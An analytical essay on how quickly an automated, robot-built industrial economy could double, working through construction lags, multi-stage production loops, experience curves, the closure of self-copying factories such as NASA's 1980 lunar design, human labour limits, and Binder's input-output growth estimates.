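Suppose, with invented numbers, that each $30,000 robot works with $570,000 of other equipment, and that the whole set produces $480,000 of new equipment a year. The growth rate is 480 ÷ 600, or 0.8 per year, so the stock of equipment doubles in 0.87 years if new equipment starts work immediately. If the robots were free, doubling would still take 0.82 years. Estimating the doubling time by dividing the robot's price by the value of its work leaves out the other equipment, which is 95% of the cost of what must be copied.

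Binder's figures have the same pattern. In his fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing is 1.4% of output, compared with 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery. He writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't affect growth significantly. That seems to conflict with his own technical post, where the doubling time lengthens from about 11 months to 18 if robots are ten times as expensive and replacing each worker takes ten times as much computing. In the invented example, a tenfold rise in the robot's price lengthens the doubling time from 0.87 years to 1.26. So the robot's price has little effect on the doubling time at $30,000 but would have more at $300,000.

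A payback time is still useful as a limit. The fourth part of *The AI industrial explosion* calculates how long one sector's capital takes to produce enough output to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use, and treats the answer as an upper bound on growth for the whole economy. For example, a steel mill that could make all the steel for a new mill in three weeks still couldn't double in that time, because the new mill also needs motors and a building. But if the steel took three years, having more motors wouldn't shorten the doubling time below that.

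### What a construction lag does

The 0.87 years above assumed that new equipment starts work the moment somebody commits the materials. In practice there is a construction lag, written τ (tau) below. If a stock of equipment K makes new equipment at a rate of a per year, the equipment that starts work today came from the smaller stock that existed τ years ago:

growth in K per year = a × (K as it was τ years ago)

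When K grows as e^(gt), the stock τ years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(gτ). Dividing both sides by today's K gives

g = a × e^(−gτ), which is the same as g × e^(gτ) = a

No simple rearrangement gives g, but a spreadsheet can find it by trial and error. With a at 0.8, and then at twice that:

| Construction lag (years) | Growth rate per year when a = 0.8 | Doubling time (years) | Doubling time if a rises to 1.6 |
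|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.17 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 1.84 | 1.28 |

Without a lag, doubling the machines' productivity, a, doubles their growth rate. In an economy with a two-year lag and a 1.84-year doubling time, doubling a raises the growth rate by only about 44%, because the extra output still takes two years to start producing. Such an economy already has more equipment under construction than in use.

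The formula also shows whether raising productivity or shortening the lag would increase growth more. A 1% rise in a raises the growth rate by 1 ÷ (1 + gτ) per cent, while a 1% cut in the lag raises it by gτ ÷ (1 + gτ) per cent. The two effects are equal when gτ is 1, which means the lag is about 1.4 times the doubling time. If the lag is longer, cutting it does more. Lags therefore matter more in faster scenarios. A six-month lag slows growth modestly in an economy that doubles every two years, but it is the main obstacle in a scenario where the economy is supposed to double every two months.

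These are steady rates, and a new system takes time to reach them. With a at 0.8, a two-year lag and nothing yet under construction, the stock doesn't grow at all for two years. The first doubling takes 3.25 years, the second 1.94 and the third 1.82, close to the steady 1.84. Bambi (2008), in *Endogenous Growth and Time-To-Build*, proved a similar result for a standard growth model in which capital takes time to build. The economy has a single steady growth path and approaches it with oscillations. A checker who applies the steady doubling time from the first day of a scenario would be well over a year too early, unless builders had already started on the next generation of plants.

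The lag to enter is usually shorter than the build time. Builders commit materials gradually, and as the first part of The AI industrial explosion points out, the last of them go in just before a factory opens, so the average material waits about half the build time. If builders spend evenly over a build time of L years, the exact growth rate is

g = ln(1 + aL) ÷ L

For a two-year build with a = 0.8, this gives a doubling time of 1.45 years. Entering half the build time as a shortcut gives 1.41 years, which is close enough for most purposes. Commissioning time after the building is complete still counts in full, because all the materials are tied up by then.

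Wear needs one more term. With δ again standing for the share that retires each year, the formula becomes

(g + δ) × e^(gτ) = a

*The AI industrial explosion* gives typical depreciation of 10–20% a year for equipment and 2–4% for structures, so 10% is a reasonable blend. In Forethought's first estimate, a is 2.6 ÷ 5.4, or 0.48 per year. With no lag or wear, manufacturing capital would double in 1.4 years, faster than the two years in the note, because new equipment would start making equipment. With 10% wear and an effective lag of one year, doubling takes 2.6 years. Raising a by Forethought's factor of two to four cuts the doubling time to between 1.4 and 0.9 years. A doubling time of "about a year" is therefore still possible with a lag, but only towards the top of a productivity range that already looks generous.

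### When several stages build one another

Treating equipment as a single stock that copies itself is a simplification, because real equipment can reproduce through several stages. For example, construction robots might build machine-tool plants, the machine tools might equip robot factories, and those factories might make more construction robots.

| Stage | Lag (years) | Value produced per year for each dollar of equipment |
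|---|---|---|
| Robots build machine-tool plants | 2 | $0.50 |
| Machine-tool plants equip robot factories | 1.5 | $1 |
| Robot factories make robots | 0.5 | $4 |

Each stage follows the same rule as before, except that its output adds to the next stage's stock instead of its own. For the first stage, with stock K₁, rate r₁ and lag τ₁, steady growth requires

g × K₂ = r₁ × e^(−gτ₁) × K₁

Every other stage has an equation of the same form, and the last one leads back to K₁. Multiplying all n equations together cancels the stocks and leaves

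gⁿ × e^(g × sum of the lags) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

In the example the lags add up to 4 years and the rates multiply to 2, so g³ × e^(4g) = 2. The growth rate is 0.58 per year, and everything in the loop doubles every 1.2 years. These are the results of some possible improvements:

| Change | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.19 |
| Halve the lag of the machine-tool plants | 1.06 |
| Halve all the lags | 0.91 |
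| Make robot factories ten times as productive | 0.80 |
| Make every stage ten times as productive | 0.44 |

A tenfold improvement in the robot factory, the stage that scenarios tend to emphasize, shortens the doubling time by only a third. Part of the reason is that the factory is one of three stages. Even without lags, a tenfold gain in one stage would multiply the growth rate by the cube root of ten, or about 2.2. The lags reduce that to about 1.5.

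All the lags on a loop add up, and no stage has slack, because the next generation has to pass through every stage. A plant outside the loop, such as one making household refrigerators, could take ten years to build without changing the growth rate.

It also makes no difference which stage gets the tenfold improvement, because the formula depends only on the product of the rates. The rule that only the scarcest link limits output applies while the stages are out of proportion. In steady growth the proportions have already adjusted, so if robot factories become more productive, the system needs fewer of them and can put the freed resources into machine tools. Getting from today's proportions to the steady-growth ones can take years.

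The loop formula gives an upper bound on the growth rate. Each stage in the example needs only the output of the stage before it, but a real robot factory also needs chips, electricity and a building. Each extra requirement can only slow the loop down. The formula also assumes that the system makes all its own parts and doesn't depend on imports.

### Whether growth speeds up with practice

With a fixed technology, the doubling time stays the same. Forethought expects it to shorten, because an industry's costs usually fall as it gains experience. An experience curve models this as costs falling by a fixed percentage each time production doubles. Forethought found no trustworthy curve for robots, so it collected estimates for other industries. The last column of the table converts these estimates into the cost reduction from each doubling.

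| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots (ARK Invest, no raw data) | 1 | 50% |

From these, Forethought concludes that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. Three of its ranges extend to ten, so five is not an especially cautious limit. The agricultural figures also count cumulative research spending instead of units produced. Using them for robots assumes that research doubles whenever the robot population does, which Forethought thinks is roughly reasonable.

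The range makes a large difference to a scenario. Suppose the system needs ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, and the first takes a year, with each later doubling shorter than the one before by a fixed proportion. The final column adds a fixed six-month construction lag and assumes steady growth within each doubling.

| Doublings needed to halve costs | Years to grow a thousandfold, no lag | Years with a six-month lag |
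|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| Costs never fall | 10 | 10 |

Even with a lag, experience could therefore roughly halve the time a thousandfold expansion takes. Without a lag, if the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, an infinite number of doublings fits into two years. The lag prevents this because cheaper machines raise *a* but don't shorten the time concrete takes to harden.

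A more basic problem with applying the curve to robots is that their growth rate also depends on how easy it is to make everything else they need. Forethought reasons that if robots become twice as easy to make, their growth rate doubles, but this is true only if everything else they need also becomes twice as easy to make. In the invented example with the $600,000 set, halving the price of the robot raises the growth rate by less than 3%. Forethought acknowledges in a caveat that any type of capital with a less favourable curve and no good substitute could become the bottleneck.

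Buildings and power lines are likely candidates because the industries that build them are old. Experience accumulates with total past production, which is tiny for humanoid robots and enormous for steel and concrete. If an industry has made 30 years' worth of its current output (another invented figure), and its output then doubles every year, its total production takes about four and a half years to double. Robot makers would double their experience several times before builders doubled theirs once.

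The best evidence for fast learning in robots is a Goldman Sachs estimate, cited by Forethought, that robot costs recently fell by 40% in a year, compared with the bank's earlier forecast of 15–20%. If production was doubling every six months, as Denain and Rivière estimate for humanoids, costs would halve about every 2.7 doublings, near the middle of Forethought's range. However, the two estimates may cover different robots or different months. Early price cuts also often come from replacing custom engineering with mass production, which a company can do only once.

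### How fast copying could become

Forethought uses animal populations to estimate an upper bound on how fast robots could ever double, and settles on "days or weeks". Some bacteria double in hours, but Forethought considers them too simple to be a good guide to machines that must rebuild a whole economy. Fruit flies are more complex, with brains, and still multiply quickly. At 29°C an egg becomes an adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. A pair could therefore become 202 adults in eight days, a doubling time of a little over a day. Rats, the more conservative comparison, can double in about six weeks in good conditions.

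Its other argument extends the experience curves to the largest robot population the Earth could power. Five percent of the sunlight reaching the planet could run 100 trillion humanoids if each used 100 watts, as the human body does. That is a billion times as many as manufacturers had made when Forethought wrote its note. The middle column shows the results for the note's three speeds of learning, starting from a one-year doubling time. The last column adds a lag of just one month to the same calculations.

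| Doublings needed to halve costs | Final doubling time, no lag | With a one-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days | 18 days |
| 3 | 9 hours | 7 days |
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 1.4 days |

A robot population can't double in a thirtieth of a second, so the fastest curve can't hold over a billionfold range. The size of the population matters much less than the choice of curve. Binder assumes that a robot draws about a kilowatt, ten times Forethought's figure, which would reduce the limit to 10 trillion robots but lengthen the slowest doubling time only from 6 days to 9. Whether the system doubles in days or weeks depends mostly on the shortest achievable lag, which the experience curves don't measure.

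The biological comparison has a similar gap, because a laboratory fruit fly eats food that other organisms and the staff have already made. It also doesn't need mines or factories to reproduce. The figure of 202 adults assumes that every egg survives. A closer analogy to an industrial system would include the crops that feed the flies and the time those crops take to grow. Forethought itself notes that flies may be too weak and too simple to rebuild an economy, and that nobody can give them arbitrary instructions.

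The flies show that something with a brain can double in about a day, but not that this is the fastest possible rate, or that a machine able to make chips and steel could come close to it. Forethought expects smaller machines to copy themselves faster, as smaller organisms do, and thinks industry might eventually move to very small ones for that reason. Data on machines are scarce. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, tabulated replication time against mass for 126 biological species but only nine artificial systems, some of which are proposals. For a scenario set in the next decade, the lags of real factories are much better evidence than the breeding rate of flies.

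## Parts and work the system cannot supply for itself

The doubling times in the last section assume that a self-expanding system makes everything it needs. Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and work that a system can supply. For most real systems it is below 100%, and the rest has to come from outside.

Suppose the system makes a share c of each new unit of equipment, and outside suppliers deliver a yearly flow M of everything else. Each unit takes 1 − c from that flow, so

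new equipment per year ≤ M ÷ (1 − c)

At 95% closure, meaning the system supplies 95% of its own parts and work, it can grow until its output is 20 times the flow of parts and work from outside. After that, output grows only as fast as the outside flow does.

In this invented example, 100 tonnes of equipment can make its own mass in new equipment each year, and nothing wears out. Closure is 95% by mass, and suppliers deliver up to 50 tonnes of parts a year.

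| Year | Outside parts used (tonnes) | Equipment built (tonnes) | Equipment at end (tonnes) | Equipment at end with full closure (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 10 | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| 3 | 20 | 400 | 800 | 800 |
| 4 | 40 | 800 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 50 | 1,000 | 2,600 | 3,200 |
| 6 | 50 | 1,000 | 3,600 | 6,400 |
| 10 | 50 | 1,000 | 7,600 | 102,400 |

The two systems grow identically for the first four years. From year five, the system with 95% closure adds 1,000 tonnes every year, so its equipment grows linearly. Storing the parts left over from the early years would add 2,500 tonnes by year ten but wouldn't restore the doubling.

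Wear eventually stops even the straight-line growth. If 10% of the equipment retires each year, the stock levels off at 10,000 tonnes. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026) describes the same problem in a settlement that needs 30,000 tonnes of equipment for 1,000 residents, starts with 3,000 tonnes and retires about 5% a year. If the settlement adds 1,000 tonnes a year, its stock never exceeds 19,900 tonnes. If it adds 3,000 tonnes a year, it reaches the target in 13 years.

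Raising closure from 95% to 97.5% halves the share of parts and work that must come from outside, so the same outside flow can support twice the output. To keep doubling its output every year on a fixed outside flow, a system must therefore halve its outside share every year. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* proposes a gradual version of this for the Moon, starting with equipment that can't fully copy itself and raising closure over time. It estimates that landing as little as 12 tonnes over about 20 years could be enough.

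### NASA's self-copying lunar factory

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982), the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study, works out what full closure would take. It describes a factory that would start as a 100-tonne "seed" on the Moon. Robots would spend a working year unpacking it and paving the site. The factory would then mine lunar soil, extract the elements it needed, and make and assemble its own parts. It would produce 100 tonnes of these parts per working year, enough for one copy of itself.

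The study's team assumed both of these numbers at the start. It chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could land roughly that much, and took one year as a trial value for the replication time. Its subsystem estimates then added up to between 63 and 146 tonnes, with a power demand of between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts. The mass range includes the assumed 100 tonnes, but the ranges are too wide to confirm the replication time.

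The study's growth figures also need care. Its table allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle during the lunar night. If each factory builds its own copy before the copy starts work, output reaches 51,200 tonnes a year after 20 calendar years. The text gives about a million tonnes a year after "just 10 years". Those are working years, equal to 20 calendar years, and the figure also assumes that every finished machine immediately helps to build the next factory. This assumption removes the construction lag described in the last section and makes output after 20 calendar years 24 times as large. One printed formula is wrong because it makes output rise with the logarithm of the number of factories. The table correctly multiplies the number of factories by 100 tonnes.

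The team cited earlier studies which found that space factories that would not copy themselves could reach 90–96% closure. It called the remaining 4–10% "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. A lunar factory could produce 10 times the mass that Earth sends it at 90% closure, and 25 times at 96%. A design described by the National Space Society falls between these two ratios. It would make about 100,000 tonnes of components a year for solar power satellites, using 7,800 tonnes from Earth, including the parts added during final assembly.

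Besides matter, the team required energy closure, meaning enough power in the right form, and information closure, meaning control of the whole process without outside help. A factory that people on Earth operate remotely could still copy its machinery, but the number of copies would depend on how many operators were available.

### Why closure by mass flatters

The NASA team calculated closure element by element. For each element, the soil a factory must process is

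kg of soil per kg of product = element's share of the product ÷ (its share of the soil × the share recovered)

Lunar soil is 13.2% iron but contains only 14.4 parts per million of copper, and the team assumed that a factory could recover 93% of each. Suppose a machine is half iron and 1% copper. Each kilogram of machine then requires about 4 kg of soil for its iron and about 750 kg for its copper. A factory that processes 5 kg of soil per kilogram of machine gets all the iron it needs but less than 1% of the copper. If copper is the only shortage, closure by mass is 99%, but the factory can finish fewer than one machine in a hundred from its own materials.

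The study found the same pattern. Processing 2 to 14 kg of soil per kilogram of product gave over 90% closure for every product mix tested. Full closure took 2,984 kg of soil per kilogram for a mix of 84 elements based on American industry, and 45 kg for the lunar factory's own design, which used only 18 elements and had aluminium wires. Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting on the same work, concluded that importing the last 5–10% might be cheaper than making it.

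These figures cover only raw elements. Silicon makes up a fifth of lunar soil, so chips barely affect the calculation even though they are among the hardest parts to make. A factory could therefore have every element it needs and still be unable to make its own controllers.

Making a missing part can require other parts that the system also lacks. For example, a factory that stops importing bearings needs grinding machines to make them, and those machines contain parts of their own. *Are self replicating machines feasible* therefore counts the tools for making each component as part of full closure. The NASA team noted that the list of parts stays finite only if each part adds, on average, fewer than one new part to the list. If each adds an average of 0.9, an initial list of 1,000 parts grows to 10,000.

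A finite list exists, since people and machines on Earth already make all the machines there are. But the team said that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy. Closure depends on where a scenario's author draws the system's boundary. The whole world has full closure, while a single country's robot industry may depend on foreign suppliers for its chipmaking tools.

### Checking each class of part separately

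Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, avoids the problem by refusing to add different classes of equipment together. For every essential class, he requires

local output + imports ≥ (retirement rate + growth rate) × equipment in use

The output has to pass inspection and be in working order before it counts. Rearranging the condition gives the fastest growth that each class allows:

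growth rate ≤ (local output + imports) ÷ equipment in use − retirement rate

The class with the lowest result limits the whole system. In another invented example:

| Class | In use (tonnes) | New supply per year (tonnes) | Retires each year | Fastest possible growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel structures | 900 | 450 | 2% | 48% |
| Motors and actuators | 90 | 36 | 10% | 30% |
| Electronics | 10 | 1.5 | 10% | 5% |

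This system can grow by only 5% a year, because extra steel can't replace missing electronics. Adding up the tonnes of all parts together would give a misleading 46%. One more tonne of electronics a year would triple the growth rate to 15%. The formula M ÷ (1 − c) also has to be applied separately to each class of part, using that class's own flow and outside share.

Turyshev warns that a factory with 99% of its mass made locally can still depend completely on the other 1%. His example is a plant that makes all 100 tonnes of finished products that a settlement wants from it each year, but imports 16.1 tonnes a year of process inputs and support, including replacements for its power system. Local supply is 100% if only finished products are counted, but the plant would eventually stop without the imports.

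A system also has to make its parts fast enough. Turyshev rechecked a published design for a robotic industry that starts with 7.7 tonnes of equipment, including eight 3D printers. At the design's nominal rates, the equipment makes 24.5 tonnes of parts a year, or its own mass in under four months. If the printers run at a fifth of their nominal speed, sunlight powers them 40% of the time instead of 70%, and a fifth of the parts fail inspection, output falls to 2.2 tonnes a year. The equipment then needs nearly three and a half years to make its own mass, even though it can make the same kinds of parts. In both cases, its complex components come from Earth.

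### Work that still needs people

The same arithmetic applies to labour. Binder argues that if humans must still do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other tasks could do the remaining one. This is M ÷ (1 − c) with the workforce as the outside flow and 95% closure. Binder adds that by the time the economy has grown that much, "we will probably have worked out how to automate those final tasks".

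At one doubling a year, output grows 20-fold in 4.3 years, and the last tasks must be automated by then or they will limit output. The argument also requires people to change jobs very quickly. If the 20 tasks start with equal numbers of workers, the remaining task employs 5% of the workforce at first, and that share must rise to 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% in successive years. If training can expand it by only 15% a year (an invented figure), moving everyone takes 21 years. If only a fifth of the workforce could ever learn the work, output can grow just fourfold.

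How far output can grow also depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table shows the results of the earlier formula for 20 equally important tasks if machines can do unlimited amounts of all but one.

| Elasticity between tasks | Growth if workers move freely | Growth if workers stay in their old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 20-fold | None |
| 0.2 | 42-fold | 2.1-fold |
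| 0.5 | 400-fold | 20-fold |

Binder's figure matches the case with fixed proportions and free movement. It is cautious about substitution but optimistic about retraining.

The need for human supervision is easy to overlook. In Turyshev's example, 100 robots each need a person's help for half an hour a day, which adds up to 50 operator-hours. At that rate, the 100 million robots in the invented claim at the start would need over 6 million people working eight-hour days. Cutting each robot's help to five minutes a day would reduce this to about a million. Supervision can also become more efficient with scale. Freitas and Zachary describe a plant that the Japanese company Fanuc planned to open in 1980, where robots would make other robots. Fanuc expected to start with 100 supervisory staff and output worth $70 million a year, and to reach $300 million within five years with a workforce of 200.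 But those numbers cover only the plant, and a check on the whole chain would also have to count its suppliers' workers.

### The weak-link argument

Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the tasks still done by humans will slow growth for decades. In their model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks is well below one, which makes every task a "weak link".

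They tested this idea on American history by supposing that the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950 while machines and workers kept improving at their actual rates. In the private business sector, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour don't explain. Better machines for the same tasks would have achieved little because the tasks left to people would have held output back.

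The exact percentage makes the result look more secure than it is. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate which tasks were automated in each year, and call this a "heroic measurement". They also assume that the tasks being automated at any time are ones where labour costs more than average. Their numbers are still preliminary.

Jones and Tonetti, like Binder, let firms shift people and machines freely between tasks, so their disagreement with Binder isn't about whether workers can move. If machines suddenly took over 19 of 20 equally important tasks and could do them without limit, Jones and Tonetti's formula would also allow at least 20-fold growth.

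In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms automate tasks gradually, switching each one when a machine becomes exactly as cheap as a worker. The switch therefore adds nothing to productivity. The gains come later, because machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. Binder instead assumes that AI soon makes machines able to do nearly all tasks, at far below the cost of a worker. Switching would then bring a large gain immediately, and seventy years of gradual automation are weak evidence about the size of that gain. They are better evidence about what would follow if automation then stopped at 95% of tasks, since improving the machines further would probably add little.

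In Jones and Tonetti's model, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if automation continues at the pace seen so far across the private business sector. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links, the tasks that hold back total output.

The two arguments also differ in scope. Jones and Tonetti's projections cover the whole economy, including services, while Binder counts physical output and considers it irrelevant whether machines can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. For a build-out chain, he is right about babysitters, because a mine or robot plant doesn't need them. But if installing the tools in a chip plant is the last task that still needs people, it limits the chain just as a shortage of bearings would.

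## How fast a whole industrial economy can grow, and how long it takes to get there

Anyone who traces a build-out chain by hand has to stop somewhere, and the calculation leaves out everything beyond that point. An input-output table avoids this problem by covering every industry in a country. It lists what each industry buys from every other in a year, including the electricity a mine uses, the turbines a power station buys and the steel in those turbines. But its categories are broad, so a shortage of gearboxes won't show up in a single row for machinery.

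### How a table replaces the chain

Dividing an industry's purchases by its output turns the table into a set of recipes:

input per unit of output = yearly purchases of the input ÷ the buyer's yearly output

If carmakers buy $60 billion of steel and make $600 billion of cars (invented figures), each dollar of cars takes 10 cents of steel. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Dividing these by the industry's annual output gives the equipment and buildings it needs for each unit it makes in a year.

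The recipes of an invented economy with only two industries might look like this:

| For each unit of yearly output | Machines | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Machines used up | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Energy used up | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Machines in place as equipment | 0.5 | 2 |

Suppose a customer orders one machine. Making it uses up 0.1 machines and 0.3 units of energy. Making those uses up another 0.07 machines and 0.06 units of energy, and so on. The chain never ends, because making machines takes energy and making energy takes machines, but the amounts shrink each time and total production approaches 1.2 machines and 0.4 units of energy. Simple algebra gives the same totals directly. The customer gets one of the 1.2 machines, and the two industries use up the other 0.2 and all of the energy.

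### The fastest steady growth

If people consume nothing, whatever the industries don't use up can become new equipment. In steady growth, each product must satisfy

output − amount used up = growth rate × amount in place as equipment

Economists write this for all products together as

(I − A)x = gKx

Here x is the list of yearly outputs, A holds the amounts used up per unit of output, and K holds the equipment needed per unit. I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The largest g that satisfies the equation with no negative outputs is the von Neumann growth rate.

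The invented economy grows fastest when it uses all its energy, because energy can't serve as equipment. The energy industry leaves 0.9 of each unit it produces for making machines, and each machine takes 0.3 units, so machine output must be three times energy output. If the economy produces 3 machines and 1 unit of energy a year, its industries use up 0.5 machines (0.3 + 0.2) and have 2.5 left to install. They already have 3.5 machines in place (1.5 + 2). The growth rate is therefore 2.5 ÷ 3.5, or 0.714 per year, and everything doubles in 0.97 years.

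Other proportions are worse. If the economy makes only twice as many machines as units of energy, its equipment can grow by at most 0.53 per year, and 30% of its energy goes unused. At four times as many, it runs out of energy.

Changing the recipes has these effects:

| Change | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Energy needs twice the equipment | 0.45 | 1.52 |
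| Machine makers need twice the equipment | 0.50 | 1.39 |
| A tenth of all equipment wears out each year | 0.61 | 1.13 |
| Machine makers use half as much energy | 1.04 | 0.67 |

Energy makes up only a quarter of the units produced, but energy suppliers hold 57% of the equipment, so a change in how much equipment energy production needs, or in how much energy the machine makers use, has a large effect. A hand-drawn chain that ended at the machine factory would leave this effect out.

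With hundreds of industries the algebra needs a computer, but the principle is the same. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that, if every industry depends directly or indirectly on every other, only one steady growth rate allows all of them to have positive output. The solution gives the proportions the industries' outputs must keep as they grow.

### Binder's estimate for a fully automated United States

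The first part of *The AI industrial explosion* applies this equation to American data. Damon Binder used the 398 categories that appear both as products and as industries in the official tables for 2017, the latest detailed set. He added the roads, water systems and public power stations that private firms rely on, which raised total capital from $27 trillion to about $34 trillion. He then subtracted wear, replaced every worker with robots and computing, and left all other production methods unchanged.

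His results depend heavily on how many hours the existing equipment runs. At current levels of use, an economy with free labour could grow by 0.61 per year. In an "emergency" case, factories run around the clock as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance. A theoretical maximum has every plant running all 168 hours of the week. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between those two. The table shows how the growth rate falls as he adds each cost:

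| Cost added | Current use | Emergency use | All 168 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mines and wells need twice the equipment | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

With everything reinvested, the emergency case doubles in 1.2 years. With consumption it takes 2.2 years.

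The 168-hour column is probably too optimistic, even as a maximum. For mining, Binder takes his hours from a survey of employees, who work 46 hours a week on average. But many large mines already run day and night in shifts, so they can't gain as much from longer hours as that figure suggests. He also assumes that a machine wears out at the same yearly rate however hard it is used. If wear rose in proportion to output, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower in the emergency case and 9 points lower at 168 hours.

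The cost of robots and computing barely affects the total at Binder's central prices, but the amount of computing needed is very uncertain. He assumes that matching a human brain takes about a quadrillion calculations a second, but the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. His pessimistic case covers only part of that range. It assumes that replacing people takes ten times as much computing and that robots cost ten times as much. If AI needed 100 times his central amount of computing, replacing a dollar of yearly wages would take about $5 of data centre instead of 5 cents, and computing would become one of the main things the economy had to copy. Writing as djbinder, he accepts that costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth a lot, but he expects the cost of running AI to keep falling.

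Binder assumes that materials wait an average of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Since builders commit materials gradually, a six-month average wait corresponds to about a year of construction. That is twice as long as the fastest factories take to build, so the assumption isn't extreme. Growth would still be rapid with much longer lags. With average waits of six months for equipment and two years for structures, and no extra mining costs, the emergency rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46, a doubling every year and a half.

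Consumption lowers the rate most, and it is also the hardest part to predict. Binder uses the Ramsey model, in which a planner weighs consumption today against more consumption later:

growth rate = (von Neumann growth rate − discount rate) ÷ elasticity

The discount rate is how much less the planner values well-being for each year of delay. The elasticity measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Binder's results fit a discount rate of about 10% a year and an elasticity of about 1.5. Studies put the elasticity between about 1 and 2, and varying it over that range would by itself move the doubling time in the emergency case from 1.4 to 2.8 years. Binder calls the result an illustration and argues that rivalry could push saving well above what such a planner would choose. Suppose two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 per year by reinvesting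 everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first has more than twice the output of the second after two years.

The result doesn't depend much on using American data. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables of 45 industries. Growth rates ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data he distrusts. The rate for the United States was 0.54, compared with 0.61 from the more detailed American tables. He couldn't find reliable figures for China, but expects somewhat faster growth there because Chinese industry uses more labour and less equipment.

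### Worse ores, scarcer oil and a new power supply

A growing economy has to dig poorer ore. Binder assumes that the mining equipment needed per tonne of metal rises in inverse proportion to the ore's grade, because halving the grade doubles the rock that a mine must process. For copper, the scarcest of the bulk metals, he estimates:

| Size of economy | Copper in the poorest ore mined | Mining equipment per tonne of copper |
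|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 |
| Twice today's | 0.37% | 1.4 times |
| Five times | 0.25% | 2 times |
| Ten times | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

At concentrations below about 0.1%, copper mostly occurs as single atoms locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as extracting it from richer ore.

Metals still have little effect on growth in Binder's calculation, because mining them is a small part of the economy. A tenfold rise in the equipment needed to mine copper, nickel, lead and zinc lowers the growth rate only from 0.788 to 0.770 per year. He estimates that all metals together would realistically lower it by about 0.02 per year. But at a growth rate of 0.59 per year, the economy would be ten times its present size in less than four years, close to the point where copper suddenly becomes much harder to extract. By then, manufacturers would have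 to be using aluminium for most wiring.

Dysprosium, which keeps strong magnets working at high temperatures, is a harder case. It occurs mixed with other rare earths, so a large increase in supply means processing 50 to 100 times its weight in metals that may have no buyers. Binder estimates that the equipment needed per tonne would rise sevenfold in an economy ten times as large. Ferrite magnets need no dysprosium, but they store only about a tenth as much energy per unit of volume, so they would be a poor replacement in a robot's joints.

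Oil would run short sooner. About 1,500 billion barrels remain recoverable, and Binder estimates that building a second economy's worth of capital would use 700 to 1,000 billion. An economy five times today's size would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion, more than remains. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, the economy would reach that size in 2.7 years. This timing is rough because the fastest-growing economy expands heavy industry, not everything that burns oil today. A reader also pointed out that factories can make oil from coal or gas, and Binder agreed that his limit applies only to present production methods. Gas would last until the economy was roughly eight to ten times its present size, and coal far longer, though with severe damage to the climate.

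He therefore also calculated how fast an economy could grow if it ran on electricity from a single source. These figures use the emergency case and projected costs for 2030, before construction lags:

| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Today's mostly fossil mix | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 1.0 |
| Wind | 0.65 | 1.1 |
| Fossil, with oil and gas costs five times higher | 0.58 | 1.2 |
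| Nuclear | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 |

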